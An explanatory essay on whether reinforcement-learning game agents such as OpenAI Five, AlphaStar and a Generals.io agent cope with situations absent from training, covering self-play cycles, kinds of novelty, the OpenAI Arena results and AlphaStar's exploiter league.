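# Do game-playing agents handle situations they never met in training?

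## What "unseen" and "memorised" mean for a game agent

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and chooses the next move or command. Many of the strongest agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays, receives a numerical reward for good or bad results, and adjusts itself to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Later that year DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, where players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map.

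People disagree about what game-playing agents such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, the best-known cases, have learned. Some take the agents' victories as a sign that they understand their games. Others think they repeat what worked in situations like those they trained on, and would fail anywhere else. The blogger orthonormal (2019), in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, complained that AlphaStar "just doesn't have a decent response to strategies that it didn't evolve". OpenAI's own team, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), wrote in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that winning one showmatch against the champions does not prove that OpenAI Five broadly understands what human players can come up with.

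### Where the training situations come from

An agent learns a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into its next action. In OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers (parameters). Its input is the history of observations so far, and its output is a probability for each available action. At each step, the network receives around 16,000 values and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, and a game has about 20,000 steps (Berner et al.). AlphaStar has a policy of the same general kind, with roughly $10^{26}$ possible choices per step. A game's state is its full situation at one moment. Go players see the whole state, but Dota 2 and StarCraft players see only part of it and have to infer the rest.

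OpenAI Five received a reward of 5 for a win, smaller rewards for things that human players generally think are good, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower, and a penalty of 1 when a hero died. Training makes actions more likely if they brought in more reward than expected, regardless of why they did.

A program that learns to tell cats from dogs trains on pictures collected beforehand, but a reinforcement learning agent learns only from states it meets while interacting with the game, as Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play*. Its behaviour therefore determines its experience, which in turn shapes its later behaviour. Plaat warns of "tunnel vision", where an agent that learns only from its current way of playing keeps sampling the same small part of the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give an example in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement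 learning*. If a policy that has learned to fight with ground units tries air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more, so training pushes it back to ground units. Random experimentation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make air units effective. This is one reason why DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games.

In a two-sided game, the opponent also shapes what the agent sees. Opponents usually come from self-play, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself. Self-play is attractive because it keeps the opponent about as good as the agent throughout training.

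### Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play assumes that the game is transitive, a property Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) define in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They write $\phi(v,w)$ for the result when agent $v$ plays agent $w$, which is positive if $v$ tends to win. A game is transitive if every agent has a single strength rating $f$ and the result is the difference in ratings, $\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$. In such a game, an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, and self-play steadily improves the agent.

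The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors, so a learner that always adopts whatever beats its last version will cycle through the same three moves forever. Results that form a circle like this are called non-transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game purely cyclic when each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others, and they prove that every game of the kind they study is a sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other. Cycles tend to appear in games such as StarCraft, where players move simultaneously or hide information.

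The practical symptom is forgetting. DeepMind's plain-language account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes an agent that keeps improving against its current self while losing the ability to beat an older one, and ends up "chasing its tail". Vinyals and colleagues measured this in a simplified StarCraft set-up. They compared plain self-play with three schemes that bring back past versions as opponents, and recorded each agent's win rate against the past version that gave it the most trouble. That rate was 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for the other schemes. Yet their scores on Elo, the rating system used in chess, were almost the same, at 1,519 for plain self-play and 1,540 for the best of the others. Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent may therefore have an excellent rating even if there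 are many strategies it cannot handle.

The standard remedy is to keep training against old opponents. In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against an even mixture of all its past policies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that many of those games are against opponents too weak to teach the agent anything, and describes a prioritised version that more often picks the opponents that give the agent trouble. OpenAI used a simpler mix for OpenAI Five, with 80% of games against the latest policy and 20% against older ones, to prevent what Berner and colleagues call "strategy collapse".

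Training against saved past versions of an agent doesn't always help, at least in the short run. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that agents for this card game did about one to three percentage points better when they trained only against the current policy than when they trained against past versions. Both methods used the learning algorithm behind OpenAI Five, with a limited training budget. The extra variety might help with longer training, but the experiment was too short to tell.

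This complicates the word "unseen", because an agent can meet a strategy ten thousand times early in training and still handle it badly at the end.

### Literal and local memorisation

An agent cannot memorise a large game in the most literal sense, by storing a move for every state, because there are too many states. Plaat gives estimates of $10^{47}$ states for chess, $10^{170}$ for Go and $10^{1685}$ for StarCraft. The exact count for Go is known. It has 171 digits and, according to the American Go E-Journal (2016), is more than $10^{90}$ times the number of atoms in the universe.

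An agent can't store even the part of the game that it visited in training. OpenAI Five, for example, learned from about 2 million frames every two seconds for 180 days, or something like 10 trillion frames, each with thousands of values. Its network has 159 million parameters, so there were tens of thousands of frames for every parameter, too many for the network to hold a record of the games.

Plaat explains that a network of this kind has far fewer parameters than there are possible states, so what the agent learns in one state also affects how it responds in others. It will produce some response to a state it has never met, but that response may not be good. New states are also common. Chess games all start from the same position but reach new states after a few moves. If "unseen" meant only that this exact state had never come up before, every strong Go program would count as handling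 unseen situations in almost every game.

The serious version of the charge is local memorisation, meaning that the agent has good responses for situations close to those it trained on, but no dependable ones further out. Such a policy is much more than a lookup table, since it covers an enormous number of states that nobody ever visited, and it may be enough to beat champions. If the training examples densely cover the situations that arise in real matches, a match will rarely stray far from one of them, and we can't tell from a win whether the agent understands the game or interpolates between nearby examples. Orthonormal makes a related claim about AlphaStar, that its training method can only produce something that plays the way a causal reasoner would have played, after a laborious process of weeding out the alternatives. If that is right, the agent would play differently from a causal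 reasoner only in situations that this process never covered.

One can test for this by moving away from familiar ground in steps. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did so with language models, which learn mainly from text. They used 500 positions of each of the following sorts:

- well-known positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
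- near positions, which they made by playing 20 random legal moves (ten per side) from the start and discarding any result that was in the database;
- far positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces a side scattered at random over the board.

Play got worse from each sort of position to the next, and the models proposed illegal moves far more often, although the rules of chess are the same in every position. When the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, their moves in the far positions were no better than random. A language model is very different from an agent that has played millions of games against itself, so this result doesn't settle anything about AlphaStar. It does show that when the local pattern occurs, play declines with distance from the training data, with no sharp edge between seen and unseen positions.

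The weak point in defining "unseen" as distant from the training data is that nobody has a measure of distance that works for every game. Two chess positions that differ by one pawn can require very different moves, and two that look nothing alike can require the same plan.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

One way around this is to sort states by how an agent could reach them, without deciding how similar they look. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early version. The paper argues that the usual test in machine learning, scoring a program on data held out from training, is hard to apply to reinforcement learning because the data depend on the agent's own behaviour. An experimenter could delete some of the agent's experience before the agent learns from it, but that would only test how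 well the agent uses what it collected, so an agent that had explored a tiny part of the game could pass.

Their division takes the finished agent and asks how it might come to be in a given state:

| State | How it comes about | Good performance there |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The agent reaches it by following its own policy from the normal start | Repetition |
| Off-policy | Some other way of playing reaches it, but the agent's own play does not | Interpolation |
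| Unreachable | No play from the normal start leads to it, though it is a valid state of the game | Extrapolation |

An experimenter can create an off-policy state by letting a human or another agent play for a while, or by inserting some random moves, and then handing control to the agent being tested. The experimenter has to set up an unreachable state by hand. The game's rules must still determine what happens next from that state, so a screen of random pixels doesn't count.

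"Good performance" here means meeting two conditions. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the reward the agent collects on average from state $s$ when it follows its policy $\pi$. Let $\hat{v}(s)$ be the agent's own estimate of that reward, and $v^*(s)$ the most that any policy could collect. The value-estimate condition, $|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta$, requires the agent to predict its own results accurately. The optimality condition, $v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$, requires it to play almost as well as possible. The tester chooses the small numbers $\delta$ and $\beta$. For repetition, the conditions must hold in every on-policy state. For interpolation and extrapolation, Witty and colleagues also require them to hold for every action the agent might take first in such a state before returning to its policy.

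An agent can meet one condition without the other. For example, an agent that correctly expects to lose, but has overlooked a move that would save it, has an accurate estimate and plays poorly. In large games the optimality condition is mostly theoretical, because nobody knows $v^*$. Witty and colleagues instead use the total reward an agent collects, which at least lets us compare two agents from the same state.

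Their small example shows why the unreachable states matter. An agent on a grid always starts from the same square on the left and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Each move takes it right, either straight or diagonally up or down, so it can never reach the squares in the upper left and lower left corners, or a pocket behind a wall. Yet an agent placed in the upper left corner could still reach the goal.

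Now suppose the agent is a plain lookup table, with one stored value for each square and move. With enough exploration, it will visit every square reachable from the start many times, until the entries for those squares are all correct. It then passes the test for repetition. It also passes the test for interpolation, because its exploration covered the off-policy squares. But nobody would say that this agent generalises, since it only looks up stored values.

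Training never updated the list's entries for the upper left corner, so they keep their initial values, say zero for all three moves. The agent therefore picks a move arbitrarily. If it reaches the goal by chance, it collects 1 after estimating 0, and fails the value-estimate condition. If it misses, it collects 0 when 1 was available, and fails the optimality condition. Only the extrapolation test matches the judgement most people would make.

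The example also shows that "off-policy" and "unseen" are different. The finished agent may never go to a state that it visited constantly while exploring, and an outsider can't tell whether training included a given state without the training records. If training always began from the normal start, the agent can't have seen an unreachable state, so there is no need to check the records.

This scheme is a good first definition for small single-player games, but it fits Go and StarCraft less well. Witty and colleagues count a state as on-policy if the agent meets it with more than some small probability, but in a game with $10^{170}$ positions, almost every individual middle-game position has a probability of practically zero. The definition therefore has to apply to types of state, which again requires deciding which states are similar. The bigger gap is that the scheme doesn't include an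 opponent.

### Four kinds of novelty

A new state, the kind of novelty that the three-way division covers, is an arrangement that the agent's play doesn't produce, in the same game with the same rules. The arrangement need not be strange. In Amidar, an Atari maze game, filling in a single line segment before the start cut a trained agent's reward to roughly a tenth.

A new opponent strategy is different because, from the agent's side, the opponent is part of how the game responds. The same action in the same state can lead to a different result against a different opponent. This often takes the agent into new states, but not necessarily right away. A StarCraft player may see an ordinary base while the enemy prepares something unusual out of sight, and by the time the screen looks odd, the player has already made the mistake several minutes earlier. Forgetting how to play against earlier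 strategies also hurts an agent here. Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent for a particular agent could gain against it.

A new level keeps the same rules but changes the layout. Researchers test this by training an agent on some layouts and testing it on layouts it hasn't seen. Success on one fixed map, like Dota 2's, gives little evidence that an agent can handle new layouts. A new game changes the rules. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) tests the two separately. It tests an agent on 32 layouts that were absent from its training, and it puts an agent trained on the puzzle Minesweeper into Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. The second test is zero-shot because the agent was not retrained.

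Some changes are bigger than a new state but smaller than a new game. OpenAI Five could play 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and an eighteenth would have brought new abilities. Dota 2's publisher also kept revising the rules. The OpenAI team switched to the version used in the championship match only eight days beforehand, keeping the existing network and training it further on the new rules. OpenAI Five's win is therefore evidence of how quickly it could adapt with more practice, but leaves open how it would have played under the new rules without that training.

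## OpenAI Five and other agents opened to the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five players have bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, and a game usually lasts about 45 minutes. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and both sides send a steady stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, along them. Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns gold, which buys items that make a hero stronger.

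OpenAI Five played a cut-down version of this game. OpenAI limited the pool to 17 heroes and removed the few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items a hero bought, the order in which it improved its abilities, and the movements of the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. OpenAI saw no reason to replace these scripts once the agent was beating the best humans with them. But the scripts matter for interpreting the agent's losses, because a fixed list of purchases can't respond to what the opponent is doing, however good the learned policy is.

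### Training for variety

Berner and colleagues varied the training games because, they write, their agents "must have encountered a wide variety of situations in training" to be robust to human strategies. So the designers tried to make sure the agent would meet as little as possible that was new, rather than counting on it to find a good answer to something wholly new.

Some of the variety came from older versions of the agent, which it faced in 20% of its training games. Each of the $N$ old versions had a score $q_i$, and training picked version $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Version $i$'s score fell by $0.01/(N p_i)$ whenever the current agent beat it, and did not change when the current agent lost. The agent therefore kept facing old versions that could still beat it and gradually stopped facing those that had become easy.

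OpenAI also varied the game itself during training. It picked both teams' heroes at random and made random changes to their starting gold, level, armour, speed and other statistics. It removed some items from each hero's usual shopping list and added others, sampled from what people buy for that hero. This was the only part of the system that used data from human games. OpenAI also randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful monster, because early agents always lost to it and had learned never to go near it by the time they were strong enough to win.

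It's hard to say how much each of these measures helped. At one stage the agents kept walking around as a group of five, so OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without this rule and found little difference. They report no such comparison for the random items or starting statistics.

### How many line-ups training covered

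Line-ups are the one kind of variety that we can count. Choose five heroes from 17 for one team, then five from the remaining 12 for the other:

$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5} = 6{,}188 \times 792 = 4{,}900{,}896.$$

By April 2019 the agent had played about 45,000 years of games against itself, according to OpenAI (2019). At 45 minutes a game, that is roughly 500 million games, or about 100 for every possible line-up. The number per line-up is lower for the final pool of heroes, because the pool changed during training, but a human team was still very unlikely to present a combination that OpenAI Five had never played.

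With all 117 heroes, the same formula gives about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ line-ups, and the same amount of training would cover fewer than one in 40 million of them. An agent for the full game would have to apply what it learned from one line-up to others more than OpenAI Five had to.

Even a hundred games per line-up leave a large gap in training, because a current or past version of OpenAI Five controlled both teams in every game. Random line-ups varied the opposing heroes, but only self-play could vary how those heroes behaved. If no version avoided every fight and sent single heroes to attack undefended buildings, none of the 500 million games contained an opponent that did.

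In an ordinary match, the teams take turns choosing heroes. The small pool also helped here, because OpenAI's program could calculate the agent's expected chance of winning for every line-up in advance. It then picked the hero that left the agent best off after the opponent's strongest reply. OpenAI Five rated the hero Earthshaker poorly, for example, because it had trouble with the geometry of one of his abilities. Drafting this way steers an agent away from heroes it plays badly, so its opponents get fewer chances to see those weaknesses.

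Expanding the hero pool was harder than early tests suggested. In a small experiment, agents trained with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than agents trained with 17, at least early in training. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the agents played the new ones at only about the 95th percentile of human players, well short of professional level. OpenAI went back to the smaller pool for the championship match.

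### From the 2017 bot to the world champions

In August 2017, OpenAI's earlier Dota 2 bot, which played one against one, beat several professionals, including Arteezy 10–0, Sumail 6–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it lost one game that week to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. It had trained with a few dozen approved sets of items, and OpenAI then added Pajkatt's.

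OpenAI then let visitors to a tournament try to beat the bot by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- A player could attract the enemy creeps just as they appeared, then lead them around the map. Dozens of creeps would end up in the chase, and eventually the bot's tower fell.
- Two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, made a player much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed a quick first kill.
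- A very skilled player could kill the bot almost immediately by landing three to five hits with an ability called raze.

The creep trick best supports the claim of local memorisation. It creates a situation that two sensible players would hardly ever reach, and the bot had no useful response. Landing several razes in a row looks more like ordinary Dota played extremely well. Not every odd idea worked. One opponent tried to distract the bot by rushing at it with a courier, and failed. OpenAI thought it could fix the three weaknesses in the same way as the wand problem. It added that the five-a-side game would need a system able to handle strange situations it had never seen.

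In August 2018, OpenAI Five, the five-a-side agent, won the first two games of a public match against a team of strong players, four of whom had been professionals. It lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost to the professional team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese stars at The International, the game's world championship. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), a third party chose the heroes for both games. The agent had also trained for only six days with the normal game's single, mortal courier, which had replaced five invulnerable ones.

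OpenAI didn't think the rule change was to blame for the agent's losses, and said the agent needed more training and fewer scripts. The agent had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. Later results support the case for more training. In October and January the agent beat the professional teams Lithium and SG Esports, including in games with line-ups fixed in the same way as at The International. But these teams were weaker than the August opponents, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to training.

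On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 champions, in two games lasting 38 and 21 minutes. OG had tried to play in ways that would be unfamiliar to the agent. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes an unorthodox line-up that OG built around the agent's supposed weaknesses, with one player using the hero Riki in the middle lane and another cutting off waves of creeps. Berner and colleagues note that humans play Riki very differently from OpenAI Five, so the agent probably faced behaviour that was rare in its training. The game was close until the team fights started and the agent won most of them.

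That is some evidence against the view that any unfamiliar play would make OpenAI Five fail, but it comes from one game. OG's captain, N0tail, thought practice would change the result. In an interview quoted by the blogger Irpan, he expected to win at least one game out of five, and to win "very very reliably" if OG could play 50. Before the public test, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a strategy far enough from the agent's training to cause it trouble.

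### The Arena

OpenAI ran that test from 18 to 21 April, opening OpenAI Five to anyone who wanted to play in an event called the Arena. Berner and colleagues say the purpose was to find out whether creative or out-of-distribution play, meaning play unlike anything that training produced, could consistently beat the agent. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat the 2017 bot and wanted to know how far they would also work against its successor.

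The Arena had some strengths as an experiment. OpenAI had switched off learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so everyone faced a frozen agent, one whose policy no longer changes. A team that found something useful could try it again. Players also shared what they noticed on Reddit and Discord, so useful discoveries could spread.

In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. That figure counts abandoned games as wins. There were 3,140 of these, and some ended straight after the draft, before either side had played at all. Without them the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games:

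$$\frac{7{,}215 - 3{,}140}{7{,}257 - 3{,}140} = \frac{4{,}075}{4{,}117} \approx 99.0\%.$$

The correction raises the loss rate from 0.6% to 1.0%. The corrected rate is probably too high, because many people quit games they were already losing.

An average hides how the losses were distributed. Only 29 teams won at all, fewer than one in a hundred, and a single team took ten of the 42 wins. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32. Each must have won at least once, which accounts for 28 wins and leaves four, so at least 24 of these teams won exactly once. (This also rules out the count in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), which has three other teams winning three games in a row. Those wins would leave 23 for 25 teams.)

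The winners were also far better than average players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 115 people beat the agent in competitive games and that their average matchmaking rating was 6,500. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. The first win came after 459 games, a little over six hours in. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, got that win, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. The team won in 45 minutes with 34 kills to 24, which sounds more like an ordinary, hard-fought game than a trick, although there were accusations of cheating.

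The team with ten wins did something different. As ONE Esports describes it, the players repeated one plan:

- They avoided team fights and spread out to attack buildings in different lanes, a tactic known as split-pushing.
- They killed the agent's creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent struggled to attack.
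- They used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to hit a building and leave.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings and went straight for the Ancient once it was exposed. The agent was slow to defend it.

These tactics are all familiar to experienced players, but together they deny OpenAI Five the large group battles it relied on. Self-play may have offered few examples of opponents who avoid such battles, since both sides of every training game had learned to value them. OpenAI also added invisibility to the agent's version of the game later, after excluding it from the first internal matches in June 2018.

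Some of the weakness may have come from the scripts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said after the Arena that the scripted parts were a clear weakness and that training would not change them. But he said the agent could still learn to deal with things like invisibility. If the scripts did contribute, the ten wins don't measure only how well the policy handled unfamiliar play.

The Arena also had a cooperative mode, in which people played alongside the agent. This was a different kind of new situation, because in training a copy of the same policy had controlled every teammate. OpenAI hadn't trained the agent for mixed teams and was surprised at how well it coped. Players said they felt supported, and one described a bot sacrificing itself to save them. But the evidence is mostly impressions like these. The exhibition match had humans and bots on both sides, so a mixed team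 was bound to win however badly humans and bots cooperated.

### Brockman's reading and Chollet's

Brockman saw the Arena as a good sign for the agent's robustness. He told GamesBeat that the whole internet had tried to break the agent and "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. An exploit here is a repeatable strategy that beats a particular agent by targeting a specific weakness, rather than through stronger play overall.

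François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, drew nearly the opposite lesson in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), using OpenAI Five as an example of skill that comes from enormous amounts of training and remains brittle. As evidence, he said that within days of its public release, human players below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

The OpenAI Five Arena lasted little more than three days. Most of the teams that beat OpenAI Five there were below champion level, but their players were mostly very strong, and at least one team was professional.

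Only the team with ten wins might have beaten OpenAI Five reliably. Several reports describe those wins as a streak. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. To have even a 5% chance of such a streak, it would need about a 74% chance of winning each game. A streak is a team's best stretch, and the same players may have lost other games while working out their plan. Still, luck is a poor explanation, because everyone else was winning about one game in two hundred. By the end, this team could very probably beat OpenAI Five more often than not.

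Chollet's claim holds for one team out of 3,193. It doesn't hold for the 24 or more teams that won only once, because one win can't show that a method is reliable. Brockman's claim also holds, because of the words "easy-to-execute". If the plan had been easy to copy, we would expect many more wins once other teams heard about it. WIN.gg reports that three teams beat the agent in the first 1,000 games. The other 26 winning teams got their first win in the next 6,257 games, which is about four per thousand games, compared with three per thousand before. With numbers this small, that difference could easily be chance.

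The two men are answering different questions. The Arena is strong evidence that OpenAI Five could cope with the unfamiliar things that most opponents did, but one successful team is enough to show that it had a serious weakness, despite the thousands of failed attempts. I think "brittle" is too strong for an agent that held up against 99% of teams, but "hard to subvert", Brockman's phrase for what he hoped future systems could be, is too generous.

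Most teams also had little chance to find a weakness, because they played an average of 2.3 games each, far fewer than the 50 N0tail wanted. Having many teams can make up for some of this, but not for strategies that few people would think of. Suppose only one team in 10,000 would ever try a particular winning plan. The chance that at least one of 3,193 teams tries it is $1 - 0.9999^{3193}$, or about 27%, so an event the size of the Arena would probably miss it.

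### A retrained agent beats OpenAI Five

Soon after the Arena, OpenAI trained from scratch a second agent that Berner and colleagues call Rerun. OpenAI Five had trained for ten months while its designers kept changing the rules, the inputs and the network, whereas Rerun had the final set-up from the start. Rerun trained for two months with about a fifth of the computing power, and then won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

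OpenAI Five beat 99% of human challengers but lost almost every game to Rerun, a closely related agent. Its record against people gave little indication of how far it was from perfect play. Rerun more likely won by being better at Dota 2 than by exploiting a weakness in OpenAI Five, because it learned by playing against itself and its own past versions and never practised against OpenAI Five.

Rerun's win rate against OpenAI Five doesn't show that Rerun was better at handling unfamiliar opponents. Rerun was trained through the same kind of self-play and had the same scripts. Results in such games can be non-transitive, so the plan that won ten games in the Arena might have worked against Rerun too.

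### Ten weeks on a public ladder

A more recent agent faced individual opponents who had much more practice against it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports tests of the agent in Generals.io, an online strategy game where two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Most of the map is hidden, and its layout changes from game to game. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against its current version, never past ones, and using no data from human games.

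From April to June 2026, the researchers entered one frozen version of the agent on the game's public ladder, where the site chose its opponents. It came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with the test and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won about 70% of its games against humans in the top rating band.

Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, is the most informative opponent. Mithraaaa played the same frozen agent 256 times, including seven games after the two-month main test, and lost 189. OG never had such extended practice. The practice doesn't appear to have produced a winning method, since the agent won 74% of their games during the test and five of the seven afterwards. None of the 24 opponents who played at least ten games during the test won more than they lost.

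This is better evidence than the Arena that strong humans can't readily learn to beat a self-play agent, though for a simpler game. It also shows that an agent can reach this level without training against its past versions. As a partial substitute, Straka and colleagues entered a version that averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They think this preserves some skill against opponents that the latest version has stopped meeting. In direct games, the averaged version was slightly stronger than the latest one.

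The ladder could also miss weaknesses in the agent. Its players wanted to win games and raise their ratings, and nobody had asked them to look for strange ways to break the agent, as OpenAI had asked players to do in the Arena. Luck also plays a larger part. The agent lost 40 of its 346 games against humans in the lowest rating band, so a single loss is very weak evidence of a flaw, and a modest weakness could go unnoticed among the ordinary defeats. One player won nine of 21 games, which could reflect a good method or good luck.

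Even Mithraaaa's 256 games are a small search by machine learning standards. During training, OpenAI Five played that many games of Dota 2 about every eight seconds on average.

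## AlphaStar against ladder players and held-out strategies

DeepMind built a much larger search for weaknesses into AlphaStar's training, with other agents as the challengers.

In StarCraft II, each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Much of the map is hidden, so players have to scout, which means sending out units to see what the opponent is building. A player who doesn't scout enough may prepare for the wrong attack.

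### A league that starts from human games

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, with one network per race learning to predict what players did in 971,000 recorded games, all by people in the top 22%. They summarised each player's strategy in a list of numbers called $z$, which covers the first 20 units and buildings in order, and everything the player had built or researched by the end. The network learned to play in the style of whichever $z$ it received. With imitation alone, these networks ranked above 84% of human players.

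Reinforcement learning started from the imitators and continued to use human games. Training penalized an agent when its choices drifted from the imitator's, and sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for following a $z$ drawn at random from human games. In a simplified test with one map and one race, an agent trained without human data had an Elo rating of 149, on a scale where a bot that never acts has zero. Pure imitation reached 936, and reinforcement learning that merely started from imitation reached 1,020. The penalty raised that to 1,400, and adding $z$ raised it to 1,540. Much of AlphaStar's variety therefore came from human games, whereas OpenAI Five's came mainly from self-play and random changes to the game.

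The next stage was the league, in which 12 agents trained at once for 44 days. From time to time, a frozen copy of an agent joined the league as a permanent opponent, and by the end there were almost 900 of them. The 12 agents had three different jobs:

- **Main agents**, one per race, were the ones DeepMind would later test against people. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on frozen copies from the whole league. The other 15% went to old main agents they had forgotten how to beat and to past main exploiters.
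- **Main exploiters**, one per race, looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. If they were winning less than 20% of the time, they spent half their games on earlier versions, which gave them easier opponents to learn from. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, its copy joined the league and it started again from the imitator.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. They trained against all the frozen copies, and had a 25% chance of starting again whenever they added a copy of their own.

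An exploiter only has to beat its target, so it can rely on a trick that most opponents would punish. Once a copy of the exploiter is in the league, the main agents keep facing the trick until they learn to counter it. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to beat everyone else.

Losing to a rare trick barely lowers an agent's average win rate over 900 opponents, so the choice of opponents matters. If a main agent beats a frozen copy in a fraction $x$ of games, it plays that copy with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $p$ controls how strongly the league favours hard opponents. With $p=1$, a copy that the agent beats 30% of the time appears seven times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and a copy it always beats never appears.

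### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the exploiters by training smaller leagues with and without them, again on one map and with only Protoss:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters added too | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column, relative population performance, compares whole leagues. It is the result one league can expect against another when each side's agent is drawn from its league's best possible mixture. The score is low if the other league has strategies that no agent in the first can counter.

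Both measures improve a lot, although the Elo figures may slightly overstate the benefit of training with exploiters. The test opponents included the first 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so a main agent that had trained with exploiters may have met similar play before.

Remembering old opponents isn't enough to make an agent strong. In DeepMind's comparison of self-play schemes, agents that trained only against past versions forgot much less than agents trained by plain self-play, but their Elo ratings were just 1,143 when they faced past versions equally often and 1,273 when they faced harder ones more often. Agents that split their games equally between self-play and hard past versions reached 1,540.

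### Anonymous games on the ladder

In summer 2019 DeepMind entered AlphaStar on StarCraft II's official European ladder, which ranks players and pairs those of similar strength. By then AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. The final version played 30 games with each race. It won 61 of the 90, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, and was rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players.

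AlphaStar's opponents had agreed that they might face it, but didn't know when they were. Scientific American reports that an earlier round of testing stopped after 50 games because players had noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games. For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts to keep players from identifying AlphaStar.

This makes the ladder nearly the opposite of OpenAI's Arena, where everyone knew what they were playing and could come back with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues write that their conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The ladder results show that AlphaStar could handle the ordinary variety of strong human play, but they don't show how long a good player would need to find a strategy that reliably beat it.

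The maps weren't new either. The game's publisher had changed the set of seven ladder maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used only the four that remained from the old set. Earlier AlphaStar agents, trained on a single map, did play on all the ladder maps by accident when someone left the map setting blank on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said they were still quite strong, though not as good as on the map they had trained on.

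### Seventeen held-out strategies

DeepMind tested AlphaStar more directly against unfamiliar opponents with 17 "validation" strategies, which it kept out of the league. For each, it fixed $z$ to a hand-picked strategy, such as early flying units, and trained an agent to follow it. This training used no exploiters. The main agents then played each validation agent 160 times at different points in the 44 days.

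The published figure shows a steadily rising curve, which must be the share of validation strategies that the main agents beat in more than 80 of the 160 games. The caption describes it the other way round, as the share of validation agents that beat the main agents. The rise would then mean that the main agents were getting worse, yet the caption treats it as evidence that the league copes with unseen strategies. The vertical axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)", and the main text reports that the main agents did better against these opponents over time.

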